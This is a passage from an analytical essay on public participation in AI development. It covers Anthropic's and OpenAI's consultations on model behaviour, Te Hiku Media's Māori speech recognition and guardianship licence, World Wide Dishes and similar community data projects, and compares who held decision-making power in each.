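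Participants in the Polis exercise saw no examples of what a model would do under a given rule, whereas the workers who labelled damaged cars had sample pictures with their guidelines. Huang and colleagues suggest providing examples next time. A few sample answers might have led a participant to add an exception for horror stories.

### How the two models differed

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. They kept everything else the same, including the human judgements used to make the models helpful and the messages used to make them harmless. This was the right way to isolate the effect of the constitution, but it meant that the public wrote principles for messages they had not chosen. Those messages were designed to provoke harmful answers, so a principle about clear or accessible explanations probably applied to few of them.

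| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, judged by people (Elo points) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, judged by people (Elo points) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo points come from chess and express how often one competitor beats another. A gap of 22 points means people would prefer the model trained on Anthropic's constitution in about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues describe the models as equivalent on harmlessness in their abstract, but report in the text that this difference was only just statistically significant. The difference is small and may be due to chance.

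The clearest difference in the public model's favour was on a test of social bias, which asks questions that the context does not answer to see whether a model falls back on stereotypes. The public model scored as less biased on all nine dimensions, and the improvement was comparatively large on disability. That fits the principle about disability. However, the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so some of the gap could be chance variation between training runs. They also had no direct measure of whether a model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on choosing principles, noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model follows any particular principle.

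In another test, the public model's answers to opinion questions resembled those of Americans slightly less than the other model's did. The difference was two to three percentage points for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this was because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. If so, the result is not a failure, because the public had asked for an impartial model.

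The researchers counted about 50% overlap between the ideas in the two constitutions, so the public had plenty to add. Yet *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) reports that Anthropic adopted only one of the publicly voted principles in its later models. The instructions had told participants they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". Their votes did govern the training of a research model, which is more than most consultations achieve. But many participants could reasonably have expected Anthropic to use their principles in its product, and they had no way to insist on it.

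### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. It contains hard rules, which nobody outside the company can override, and defaults, which developers and users can change. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports asking about 1,000 people in 19 countries for their views on model behaviour. About a third lived in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own languages.

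Participants, who did not read the Spec, each saw between five and 20 messages from imaginary users, chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For every message they ranked four possible answers, explained the ranking, scored some ready-made criteria and could add their own criteria. People judged concrete answers to contested questions, which avoided the main weakness of the Polis exercise. But the company chose the questions, and models wrote all the answers.

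OpenAI then gave the Spec to a language model and had it rank the same answers. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. This figure measures agreement with how one model applied the Spec, and OpenAI points out that the model had already been trained on data about human preferences. Some of the agreement may have come from that training rather than from the Spec.

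Researchers and models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. A researcher who read people's explanations noticed that they wanted the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method had missed this preference. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally and did not show participants the final versions. OpenAI says that a proposal was less likely to succeed if it concerned a rule higher in the Spec's hierarchy.

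One of the adopted changes concerned political writing. The Spec had already allowed general persuasive political content, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI consultancy's summary of the exercise. The new wording, in the version OpenAI (2025) published that October, allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience" and adds that this applies whatever the topic, politician or party. The change makes the rule clearer but hardly alters what it permits.

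OpenAI turned down two larger requests, at least for now. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI refused because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale. In an example from the October Spec, a 41-year-old father describes himself and asks the chatbot to change his mind about a candidate. The chatbot should give him general arguments but not tailor them to him, because otherwise anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. A large share of participants also supported erotica for consenting adults. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) and OwnYourAI both report that the company postponed this until it had done more research and product work, and OwnYourAI adds that it needed proper safeguards.

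The reason for refusing tailored persuasion is good. Someone ranking four answers to one message sees a single conversation and has no reason to think about the effect across a million. But that is a reason to tell participants about the risk and ask them again, which OpenAI does not report doing. It does acknowledge that people judged answers without weighing principles against each other, and that they need more context and time to deliberate.

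### From 15 criteria to four

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, shows in more detail how a project can narrow what the public wrote. It published the criteria that the same participants had written and scored, as lists for marking a model's answers. The researchers first used language models to remove criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or contradictory, such as one requiring the chatbot to be neutral and also take a side, which left about 15,000 criteria for 986 messages.

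The fuller of the two published versions keeps all of these, an average of 15.4 per message. The shorter version has at most four per message, chosen because they have high average scores and do not conflict. One message asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full list for that message, one criterion is that the chatbot should avoid moral or religious commentary unless asked, and another is that it should include the Islamic context. Neither is in the short list, whose four criteria are a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies.

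The researchers tested both versions on new answers, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones. With either version, people preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, so cutting the list to four barely reduced predictive accuracy. But accuracy averaged over everyone will hardly change when a criterion that only a few people cared about is removed. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants. Unlike a dataset of majority votes, the full list, if published, at least lets other people see what was left out.

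### What companies have an incentive to do

Some of the obstacles predate both exercises. Between September 2022 and January 2023, Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine people who worked in AI companies and three outside experts about public participation in commercial AI laboratories (*Going public*, 2023). Most of the 12 were interested in participation, but few could describe a project of their own in any detail.

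The interviewees said that participation cost a lot, that nobody was clearly responsible for it, and that companies did not reward the people who did it. Some had to justify it to colleagues as a source of revenue, even when they believed in it for its own sake. Companies also had little incentive to publish what they had tried, because the details might be commercially valuable or attract bad publicity. One interviewee took participants' views back to the company and was told to "go back and get a different answer".

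Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have both published their methods and much of their data, so the finding about secrecy is partly out of date, but the finding that participants had no power to decide anything has held up better. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that public feedback, including deliberate efforts to gather democratic input, has led to many changes. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final text.

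In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. Authority is also divided much as before. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users can therefore decide a good deal about their own conversations but have no say in the boundaries.

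Some of Groves and colleagues' interviewees thought regulation could change companies' incentives. Two cited the US approval process for medical devices, which they said requires patient involvement. A legal duty would address the problem of cost, since competitors would have to pay too. But it would not by itself make the involvement meaningful, and one interviewee expected companies to look for ways around any rules.

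### Smaller decisions for particular uses

Even a company with the best intentions would find it hard to get useful comments from the public on a product as general as a language model. The people Groves and colleagues interviewed found this easiest with a specific product, because participants could picture its effects. One interviewee had brought members of the public together to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general, but the exercise lacked focus and their company did not think it had been useful.

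This limit might be called a participatory ceiling. The more uses a model has, the fewer rules its stakeholders can agree on for all of them, and the vaguer those rules become. "Choose the response that is most worthwhile", another of the public's 75 principles, would suit almost any use but gives almost no guidance on which response to choose. *C3AI* cites research which found that a few very general principles can make a model fairly harmless, but that specific ones are better for controlling the details of its behaviour. So participants who can agree only on general principles have the least influence over those details, where their knowledge would be most useful.

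One answer is to leave the general model to its developer and let people write rules for a particular field. Peter and Devlin cite a 2024 paper in which Suresh and others argue that participation has to focus on specific domains, because discussing general-purpose systems frustrates people and limits what they can contribute. A domain-specific layer for advice to tenants, for example, might consist of principles, test cases and extra training data. A tenants' association could then decide whether the chatbot should mention rent strikes, and check its answers against cases its members know. The association could not decide how the underlying model was trained or override the developer's hard rules.

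Peter and Devlin want to go further and decentralise alignment, the process of adjusting a model's behaviour to somebody's values. They argue that companies now use it to decide which views a model repeats and which it suppresses, and so strengthen their influence over what people know. They would let communities make those decisions for their own uses, on three conditions: developers should say whose values a model follows and for what purpose, conflicting views should be able to coexist, and participants should have real influence over training and evaluation.

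Peter and Devlin contrast a chatbot that advises voters with a ghost in a video game. One constitution would serve both badly. A rule that favours the least scary response would ruin the ghost, while voters need a fair account of political parties, which the ghost has no reason to mention. Peter and Devlin point to models whose weights anyone can download, which communities can already adapt to their own needs.

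Decentralising in this way would leave some of the same problems at a smaller scale. A community has minorities too, and its leaders may be no keener than a company to hear from them. The work needs funding and engineers, so groups that have both will find it easier to get a model that suits them. People use general chatbots for many things that no organised community oversees, so the developer's defaults would still matter. OpenAI has raised the possibility of publishing several sets of defaults, each reflecting different values. That would give people a choice that a single Spec does not, although the company would presumably still write the sets.

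## Datasets run by the communities that supply them

The people who ranked a chatbot's answers for OpenAI had no say in what the chatbot was for, but in a few projects the people who supply the data, or others close to them, set the goal. One such project is run by Te Hiku Media, a tribal radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand. The Māori speakers whom Birhane and colleagues gave as an example of collective exploration made their recordings for this project. The station has kept an archive of its broadcasts since 1990 and now builds software that recognises Māori speech.

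### How Te Hiku collected and labelled speech

Te Hiku wanted to help restore a language that colonial policy had aimed to remove for more than 150 years. Transcripts would open up the archive to learners, but no commercial product could make them. In *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, a set of slides about Te Hiku's work, Mahelona (2022) wrote that "Big tech didn't (yet) care". The station therefore had to build its own models.

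According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, Te Hiku's staff began by explaining the project to elders and asking them to come in and read phrases aloud. They wanted elders' voices because the archive is full of them. But a model needs far more speech than a few elders can record, including speech from children, middle-aged people and learners. Te Hiku therefore ran a public campaign called Kōrero Māori, and in ten days more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, about 80 each. Reading aloud is an efficient way to collect labelled speech because the project already has the text of each recording.

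Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), seven members of Te Hiku's staff, explain in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that language specialists employed by the station transcribe or review recordings before anyone uses them to train or test a model. The specialists can remove offensive material and hold back knowledge that only certain people should have. They also choose recordings to suit each tool's purpose. For a tool that teaches pronunciation, they pick native speakers whom learners would want to imitate. For one that has to transcribe everybody, they look for a fair mix of ages, genders, tribes, and native and second-language speakers.

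The training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, and the model's word error rate on Te Hiku's own test sentences fell from 27% to 10%. The team also changed the model's design over the same period, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra data alone.

The staff owned the project but still had to meet its technical requirements. Training clips could last at most 60 seconds, so they had to cut up longer recordings. They had made their own rule that numbers should be written as numerals, but the transcripts did not follow it consistently. Some had spaces after the commas, as in "1, 000, 000", and the model struggled to learn long numbers as a result.

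### A lower error rate and a worse model

Word error rate compares a model's transcript with a correct one:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the correct transcript

One version of Te Hiku's model often missed the second speaker's words in interviews. The language specialists made an hour-long test from radio news items with several voices, and the team created more training examples by joining recordings of different people. The new model had a lower word error rate.

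The specialists then found a new fault in its transcripts. In the far north, native speakers commonly pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo", though the spelling stays the same. Earlier models had handled this, but the new one sometimes wrote *whakamua* (forward) as "haka mua", which is gibberish. It also confused two small words, *ko* and *kua*, but the sentence was grammatical with either.

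Word error rate hardly distinguishes these faults. "Haka mua" counts as two errors, one wrong word and one extra, while writing *ko* for *kua* counts as one. If a model makes 50 new errors on northern pronunciations but 200 fewer elsewhere in a 10,000-word test, its error rate still falls by 1.5 percentage points.

Te Hiku answers to the five tribes of the far north, and the team decided that it could not release a model that failed on their speech, though it was willing to release one that confused *ko* and *kua*. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English had caused the "wh" problem, since an "h" sound in English is usually written with the letter "h". They added about 90 hours from Kōrero Māori, with speakers from around the country, and more than 500 hours of artificial speech that switched between the two languages. This fixed the problem and lowered the error rate further.

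Some of the brokers Cooper and Zafiroglu interviewed also described local experts who could decide that a model was not ready. At Te Hiku, the people who found the fault could also help change the training data, and no client was waiting for delivery. A contractor paid to reduce the error rate might well have delivered the earlier version. This is one case, and Leoni and colleagues are describing their own work, but they say specifically what they would and would not release, which makes their account more convincing than a general claim to put the community first.

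### Guardianship instead of open release

Te Hiku shares its tools under what it calls a Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence. In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), the Māori technologist Amber Craig similarly describes information as a living treasure for people to look after rather than own.

One version of the licence covers Kaituhi, Te Hiku Media's transcription service. Whoever submits a recording keeps guardianship of it and decides whether Te Hiku Media may use it to improve the software. Another version, for the programming interface that Kaituhi runs on, forbids surveillance, tracking and building collections of Māori language (Kukutai, 2024). Without the ban on collections, a company could run thousands of hours of Māori broadcasts through the interface and train a rival model on the transcripts.

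Te Hiku's partnerships with outside organisations also come under the licence, according to ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Te Hiku keeps the recordings, and Mahelona advised other communities not to store theirs on "free" platforms such as YouTube and Facebook. Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, told Scoop (2024) that the big companies' tools had poor pronunciation, but that the larger problem was that the teams that made them had no proficient Māori speakers. On this view, giving the companies better recordings would improve the tools without changing who controls them.

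The policy has drawbacks. Many Māori people presumably use Google's and OpenAI's products already, and those products would probably handle the Māori language better with more good recordings. Researchers elsewhere also have less to study and cannot easily check Te Hiku's results. But a community can relax a restrictive licence later, whereas nobody can recall an open dataset once other people have copied it, as with ORBIT's videos.

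A licence also restrains only people who respect it or whom its owner can afford to sue, and it doesn't cover Māori speech that companies collect elsewhere on the web. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* links to an evaluation of OpenAI's Whisper whose title calls the model a "case study in Colonisation".

Te Hiku held the same position in late 2025, when Jones argued for Māori control of the technology in *Peter-Lucas Jones* (2025), an episode of the podcast Something for the People. According to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*, Te Hiku's largest project, Papa Reo, is meant to let smaller Indigenous groups build their own language tools and keep control of their data. If it works, those groups will share software and expertise without having to pool their recordings.

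### Who pays, and for how long

Te Hiku could refuse commercial offers partly because it had other money. Its speech recognition research was paid for with money from a Māori claim to a share of the 4G radio spectrum under New Zealand's founding treaty, and by 2022 Te Hiku had received $15 million in funding, according to Mahelona. The country's ministry for business and innovation is funding Papa Reo for seven years. Few community radio stations could raise close to this much.

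The station also depends on commercial technology. Its current model uses NVIDIA's version of a standard design, and Mahelona listed Amazon's storage service and a New Zealand provider among the options for storing data. Renting storage from a company is very different from letting it train on the data, but the company can still raise its prices.

A newer project has less secure support. Te Taka Keegan and colleagues at the University of Waikato made a synthetic voice for the dialect of the Waikato and Maniapoto tribes, using recordings of one respected speaker. Google paid for it with an unrestricted grant, according to AcademicJobs' *University of Waikato Leads Māori-Led Sovereign AI with Dialect Voice Innovation*. If that is right, Google gained no control over the voice. A company in Wellington donated a year of hosting and computing power to run it, after which somebody will have to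 pay for both.

### Which Māori speakers decide

Keegan does not plan to release the voice publicly. He is discussing its future with the speaker's three tribes and thinks they should have guardianship of it "rather than the university", according to Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026).

He also objects to a single "pan-Māori" voice, because dialects differ in pronunciation and vocabulary. "Voices are identity, really," he told 1News in *What is real?* (2025), and he hopes other tribes will make their own. In Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Maori led sovereign AI* (2026), he argued that a general, common form loses much of the language's richness. However, each separate voice needs its own speaker, recordings and money, just as splitting the feminicide labels by language doubled the organising. A small tribe may therefore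 have to use a general voice or have none.

"The community" is therefore ambiguous in Te Hiku's case too. Its staff delayed a release because of their duty to five northern tribes, but they fixed the model partly with recordings from people all over the country. Leoni and colleagues describe no way for a southern tribe to delay a release over its own dialect. The licence requires benefits for Māori people, and it is mostly Te Hiku that judges what counts as a benefit. Those judgements are still made much closer to the speakers than they would be in California. Anyone who disagrees would have to persuade the station or start another project, as Keegan's team did for Waikato.

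### A form that its contributors helped to write

Siobhan Mackenzie Hall, a South African researcher at Oxford, started World Wide Dishes, a collection of foods and the customs around them, in October 2023, without the backing of a tribe or broadcaster. She recruited other organisers, many of them active in African machine learning groups. The organisers wanted to test whether image generators and language models could accurately depict or describe food that the web covers poorly. Volunteers entered 765 dishes from 106 countries, mostly during April 2024 (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025, *The Human Labour of Data Work*). *The World Wide Recipe* (Magomere, Ishida and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of contributors as 201, while *The Human Labour of Data Work* gives it as more than 170.

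The organisers chose the goal, but most of them came from the places they were asking about, and they let other people change the form. In focus groups before the collection began, community members said what somebody would need to know about a dish. The organisers added fields as a result, and say they would not otherwise have thought to ask about some customs, such as the utensils people use or the time of day they eat a dish.

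Other changes made it easier to take part. The website had to work on slow 2G phone connections, and 62% of contributors used a phone. Testers could translate the university's consent form but not understand it, so the organisers wrote a short version and explained terms such as "cookies". Contributors also asked for WhatsApp groups instead of mailing lists. Where people in the Democratic Republic of Congo could not get online, a local volunteer filled in the form for them.

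The project had no ground truth, which most labelling projects need. Contributors could link a dish to several countries, and the organisers did not rule on where it came from or which recipe was authentic. They merged duplicate entries only within the same country.

When outsiders set the categories, they can overlook distinctions between local dishes. World Cuisines, a larger dataset drawn from Wikipedia and related sites, has ten entries for Italian stuffed pasta but only one for "pottage", which it assigns to many countries. World Wide Dishes has separate entries for three Nigerian pottages, *adalu*, *úkwà* and *akìdì*. By matching names, Magomere and colleagues found that 462 of their dishes were missing from World Cuisines. Differences in spelling may inflate that figure, but much of the collection is probably new.

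### What the fields could not hold

The form still had to turn meals into entries that software could compare. One organiser described a dish made with cassava in one part of a country and maize meal in another, so the organisers recorded ingredients separately. A list can include both cassava and maize meal, but it does not show who uses which unless somebody adds a comment or a second entry.

Languages were also hard to classify. The organisers gave each one a standard code, and marked several, including Cajun and Yambassa, as "miscellaneous". They report names in 131 languages, but their tally lists Kikuyu and Gikuyu separately, although these are two names for one language and share a code. Keeping the contributors' own names for languages was respectful, but it made the count less reliable.

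The largest loss was probably the conversations behind the entries. Many contributors had grown up eating dishes they couldn't cook and found little about them online, so they rang their mothers, sisters and grandmothers. The form credits one contributor per dish and has no field for who taught whom. Hall and colleagues suggest that future tools should let several people work on an entry, which would be fairly easy to build. A grandmother's explanation can go in a comments box, but most of it won't be used by a program that compares dishes.

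Unlike Te Hiku, whose licence restricts what other people can do with its data, World Wide Dishes planned to release its dataset openly, so the organisers needed proof that they had the right to share every photograph. Many contributors had uploaded pictures from the web, and the organisers deleted any whose licence they could not confirm. The finished collection has 372 images, of which contributors uploaded only 71.

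### Unpaid mediators and uneven coverage

The project relied on participation brokers, whom it called community ambassadors, to recruit contributors, translate entries, check dishes from their own regions and hold office hours to explain image licences. The ambassadors and contributors were unpaid because the project had no money to pay them.

Posts on social media brought in few dishes, so the ambassadors approached people they knew. One thought people trusted her because she had organised free classes in Lagos for more than six years. Others were selective because they were asking friends and relatives to work unpaid. To encourage entries, ambassadors showed people how badly existing AI systems depicted their food. Hall and colleagues worry that this amounts to telling people to take part or be left out, when better data may do little to address the reasons they are excluded.

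These accounts come from nine organisers who had also served as ambassadors. They are good evidence of the work involved and of how uneasy some organisers felt about it. But the researchers did not interview ordinary contributors, who might have felt either less or more exploited than the organisers feared.

Relying on personal networks also made the coverage uneven, with about two-thirds of the dishes coming from Africa. The project's public leaderboard, which ranked countries by number of dishes, shows that only a few people represented some countries. Its counts are slightly higher than those in the final dataset.

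| Country | Dishes | Contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 103 | 22 |
| Kenya | 87 | 21 |
| Algeria | 85 | 4 |
| South Africa | 82 | 15 |
| Philippines | 33 | 1 |
| United States | 33 | 10 |

One person supplied every dish from the Philippines. The entries may all be accurate, but they reflect that person's region, family and taste. Nigeria had 22 contributors, and even they could not cover the whole country. An ambassador there noticed that the Hausa, one of the country's largest ethnic groups, were under-represented, and asked a Hausa acquaintance to share the form. This worked because she knew which group to look for, which she could not have learned from a leaderboard that counted only countries.

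The dataset did serve its purpose. People from six countries reviewed pictures that three generators had made of their local dishes. They judged that DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model from 2023, had drawn the right food in 83% of the American images but only 16% of the Nigerian ones. The generators are old now, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but other people can repeat the test. OpenAI and Google donated computing resources to the project, so OpenAI was supporting a test of its own models. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, but a company could make an unfavourable test harder to repeat by withdrawing its support.

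### Contributors who build the models

Hall and colleagues describe Masakhane as an open, continent-wide research effort on machine translation for African languages, and as an example of community members developing models for one another. It goes further in closing the gap between contributors and engineers, because some of the people who supply or check the sentences also train the models.

A Yoruba speaker training a translation model may find that half the sentences in her dataset leave out the accents that mark tone. She can restore the accents or remove them all without a client's permission, and she understands what the language and the model would lose with each choice. But she has to choose one, because the model will learn poorly from a mixture. She also needs many thousands of sentences in a format her software can read, and someone to pay for the computer.

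Community ownership therefore removes the needs that came from other people's plans, such as a client's deadline or an outsider's list of categories. The needs that come from how models learn remain, but the people affected can now decide how to meet them. Ownership does not make everyone in the community equally able to decide. For example, most of the organisers of World Wide Dishes were machine learning researchers, unlike the grandmothers who knew the recipes.

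## Which limits moved and which held

Te Hiku's staff could delay a release and change the training data when they found a fault. Participants in most other projects made smaller decisions. The table compares who made the main decisions in ten projects, starting with the car photographs in Sofia as a commercial baseline. Where nobody else had a formal say over later use, it lists whoever held the data.

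| Project | Goal | Categories | Data | Labels | Disagreement | Later use | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car damage, Sofia | Client | Client | Client | Workers | Coordinator, for the client | Client | Client |
| Blind people's belongings (ORBIT) | Researchers | Participants named objects; researchers set video types | Participants, within filming rules | Participants | Nothing to settle | Anyone, under an open licence | Researchers |
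| Disability image libraries | Microsoft | Organisations, within a set structure | Organisations | Organisations' leads | Leads, after consulting members | Organisations | Microsoft |
| Stuttering guidelines | Researchers, one of whom stutters | Participants, from an existing list | Researchers | Annotators, then data stewards | Later reviewers | Researchers | Researchers |
| News about feminicide | Organisers | Organisers, from participants' proposals | Both | Participants | Discussion within language groups | Organisers | Organisers |
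| School software (exercise only) | Researchers | Teachers, students and engineers | Teachers, students and engineers | None made | Discussion | Teachers, students and engineers | Not on the agenda |
| Anthropic's public constitution | Anthropic and its partner | Public wrote principles; researchers selected them | Anthropic | A model | Consensus score | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Model Spec survey | OpenAI | OpenAI; public added criteria | OpenAI | Public | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
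| Māori speech (Te Hiku) | Station | Station | Station and volunteers | Station's language specialists | Station | Station, under its own licence | Station |
| World Wide Dishes | Organisers, mostly from the places covered | Organisers and community members | Contributors | Contributors | Several answers could stand | Anyone | Organisers |

In most of these projects, participants supplied the labels or helped write the labelling rules. They rarely chose the goal, and none could end a project that somebody else had started. Some could withdraw their own material, as ORBIT's participants could with their videos.

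### What would remove each limit

The limits on participants were of four kinds, most easily told apart by what would remove them. Technical necessities remain as long as the project trains a model, because training requires machine-readable data, labels that mean the same thing throughout, and enough examples. Other limits would go if the project had more money or time. Habits and conventions may go as soon as somebody questions them. Limits that protect the interest of the sponsor, meaning whoever runs or pays for the project, go only if the sponsor gives up something it wants, such as a product or control of the data.

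One rule can combine several of these limits. Microsoft's figure of about 20 pictures per sub-theme reflected both a technical need for balance and a limit on the leads' work. A participant who hears only that the model needs 20 pictures can't tell which part of the rule is negotiable.

### Habits and budgets

Labelling instructions were the easiest to change. People who stutter narrowed the definition of "interjection" to fillers that come from stuttering, and each disability organisation chose its own term for its members. These changes put little burden on the project because they didn't alter the format of the data that engineers received.

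Projects also did not have to use majority vote. World Wide Dishes let a dish belong to several countries, the feminicide groups talked through their disagreements, and the stuttering team proposed successive reviews. But a minority view could still disappear where one person had the final say. Dropping majority vote protects people with minority views only if the project keeps their answers or lets them argue their case before anyone decides.

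Abandoning the feminicide project's single worldwide label scheme answered participants' objections and also served the model's need for consistent labels. Teachers who objected to labelling students' moods had more difficulty getting their project changed, because a system that judges engagement depends on such labels.

A request therefore seems more likely to succeed if it helps the model, or at least does not harm it. Ten projects are too few to establish a rule, and there are exceptions. ORBIT's researchers accepted a loss of about five percentage points in accuracy so they could ask each person for fewer objects. Little People of America restricted access to a library that its contract had required it to release openly.

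When money or time ran short, organisers were more willing to reduce the work, as ORBIT's organisers did, than to find more money. The feminicide annotators had no say in their pay, the Portuguese speakers were still waiting for their own workshop when the paper appeared, and World Wide Dishes paid nobody.

### Formats and goals

Every project, including those run by people from the communities concerned, needed data in a fixed format that software could read. Te Hiku had to cut its recordings into clips of at most a minute, and World Wide Dishes had to turn meals into fields on a form. Giving participants more power over decisions would not have changed this. But machine learning seldom requires the exact format that participants are first given, and they did influence which one a project used. For example, community members added fields to the World Wide Dishes form.

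Sponsors nearly always set the goal before participants arrived and did not change it afterwards. The mathematics does not require this, but a sponsor that changes its goal no longer gets what it set out to build.

A limit can also hold because nobody challenges it. Participants in the school workshops never discussed whether the software should exist, and Anthropic asked the public how a chatbot should behave, not whether to train one. The feminicide project came closest to testing such a limit, because its participants questioned whether to build an AI tool at all, but the organisers kept the final decision. The evidence that companies made the final decision is clearer for smaller questions, such as how many of the public's principles Anthropic adopted and whether OpenAI would allow tailored political persuasion.

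People from the groups concerned set the goal at Te Hiku, and largely did so at World Wide Dishes, because they had started the projects. In these ten projects, the goal depended much more on who owned the project than on what participants told the owner.

### Evidence from a wider range of projects

Researchers usually write in detail about projects they find interesting, so these ten are a poor sample. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a broader survey, seems to contradict them. It mapped 131 participatory AI projects and counted each one at every stage where people took part.

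| Stage | Projects | Share of 131 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

On these figures, people help to define the problem more than twice as often as they help to collect data. Yet Delgado and colleagues found that stakeholders shaped the system's scope or purpose in only eight of 80 projects.

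Much of the difference probably comes from which projects each study included. Mushkani required public evidence that affected people, their representatives or frontline staff could influence decisions, and concentrated on public, civic and humanitarian work. This excludes many projects in which people supply data without deciding anything. The largest group on the map is made up of 39 community-led projects, and communities that lead a project can be expected to help choose its goal. Taking part in defining a problem also involves less influence than deciding what the problem is.

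Mushkani warns that the counts are not estimates of how common each kind of participation is. The searches used mainly English and German sources, and four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Kenya) account for 71 of the 131 records. The map still supports participation brokers' account that model development was the hardest stage to open to participation.

A systematic review of 27 data projects found a very different pattern. People or organisations from outside took part in acquiring data in 21 of them, but in planning in only five. The review, *Facing the ambiguities of participation in data-driven projects* (Fassbender, Kuehnlein and Henderson, 2025), selected the projects from 1,642 search results from 2012 to 2022. It included any project that relied on data, whether or not it used AI, and most of the 27 concerned health or the environment.

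Even those five gave outsiders very different amounts of power. In one, Indigenous representatives and researchers drew up a binding agreement on how to govern the data. In another, the organisers interviewed 52 scientists and patients about data sharing and then wrote the policy themselves.

Fassbender and colleagues distinguish participation in labour, which includes donating data, from participation in making rules and decisions. The two often involved different people. Projects that needed labour, such as a count of garden birds, tended to accept anyone interested, while those that offered a say in the rules tended to choose experts or patient representatives. In one extreme case, volunteers submitted records of killings by American police to a project run by a single journalist. If a labelling project responds to criticism by appointing an advisory panel, its labellers may therefore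 have no more say than before.

A limit on participation can also protect the people it excludes. The organisers of a database on chemical hazards in building materials limited outsiders' role in governing it to keep lobbyists from influencing it. A project mapping pedestrian routes planned to hand control to participants gradually, so that it would keep working in the meantime.

The 2025 recruitment study *RelAItionship Building* gives more detail on the limits of money and time, based on interviews with five researchers who had worked with communities. One found this work harder to fund than defence or security research, and another said there was little money for maintaining a system once it was built. A third had left out a group of stakeholders because the approvals and other arrangements could have added years to their project.

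Several also needed technical results for their careers, so time spent with a community left less time for work they could publish. Publishable results are also a sponsor's interest, although the sponsor here is a university rather than a company.

Three of the five researchers said that tools they had built for non-profit organisations were no longer in use. In some cases the researchers had moved to another university, and in others the organisation had changed how it collected data, which made the tool obsolete. Whatever its agreement with the researchers says, an organisation can in effect veto a tool by no longer using it, an option that the people the tool assesses usually don't have.

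### Contributors who left decisions to the organisers

Some organisers offer more power than participants want. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) describes eight months in 2024 at Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation that makes datasets for dealing with online abuse. Chandhiramowuli helped Tattle develop its principles on pay and governance while studying it, so this is partly an insider's account.

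The contributors, who included social workers, journalists and activists, had encountered such abuse themselves or worked closely with its victims. In one project, they expanded a list of more than 650 slurs in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. They pointed out that some sexual slurs also demean sex work as an occupation, and suggested adding "profession" as a category.

In the other project, 23 people helped write Hindi prompts for testing whether language models respond safely. The funder, an engineering consortium called ML Commons, had a fixed list of 12 hazards. Tattle chose hate as the first hazard to cover, and the group chose sex-related crimes as the second. Contributors then argued that the category should focus on sexual violence instead. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues report that contributions like these led to new labels and changed the scope of the hazards.

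Tattle paid 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour for the prompts, roughly ten times the usual rate for data work in India. Fewer people came than it had budgeted for, so it shared out the remaining money, which raised the payment for each workshop by about half. Even so, one past contributor declined to join because the pay was too low. Tattle also concluded that it was unlikely to win funding for a larger dataset made this way, because funders would consider it too expensive. A generous organiser can therefore relax the limit on pay for a pilot, but not for the datasets that companies use.

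Tattle also wanted contributors to help govern the datasets. One question was whether social media companies, which had long neglected abuse in Indian languages, should get the list of slurs for free. Most contributors thought such decisions were outside their expertise and should be left to Tattle. Most of those who gave an opinion favoured giving the platforms the data because it might protect somebody, but one pressed for more control over the licence.

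Contributors changed the categories, but here too the organisers had chosen the goal, and online abuse was not everyone's main concern. According to Tattle's research lead, some of the journalists had faced physical violence, and one of them asked why anybody was trying to solve online abuse at all.

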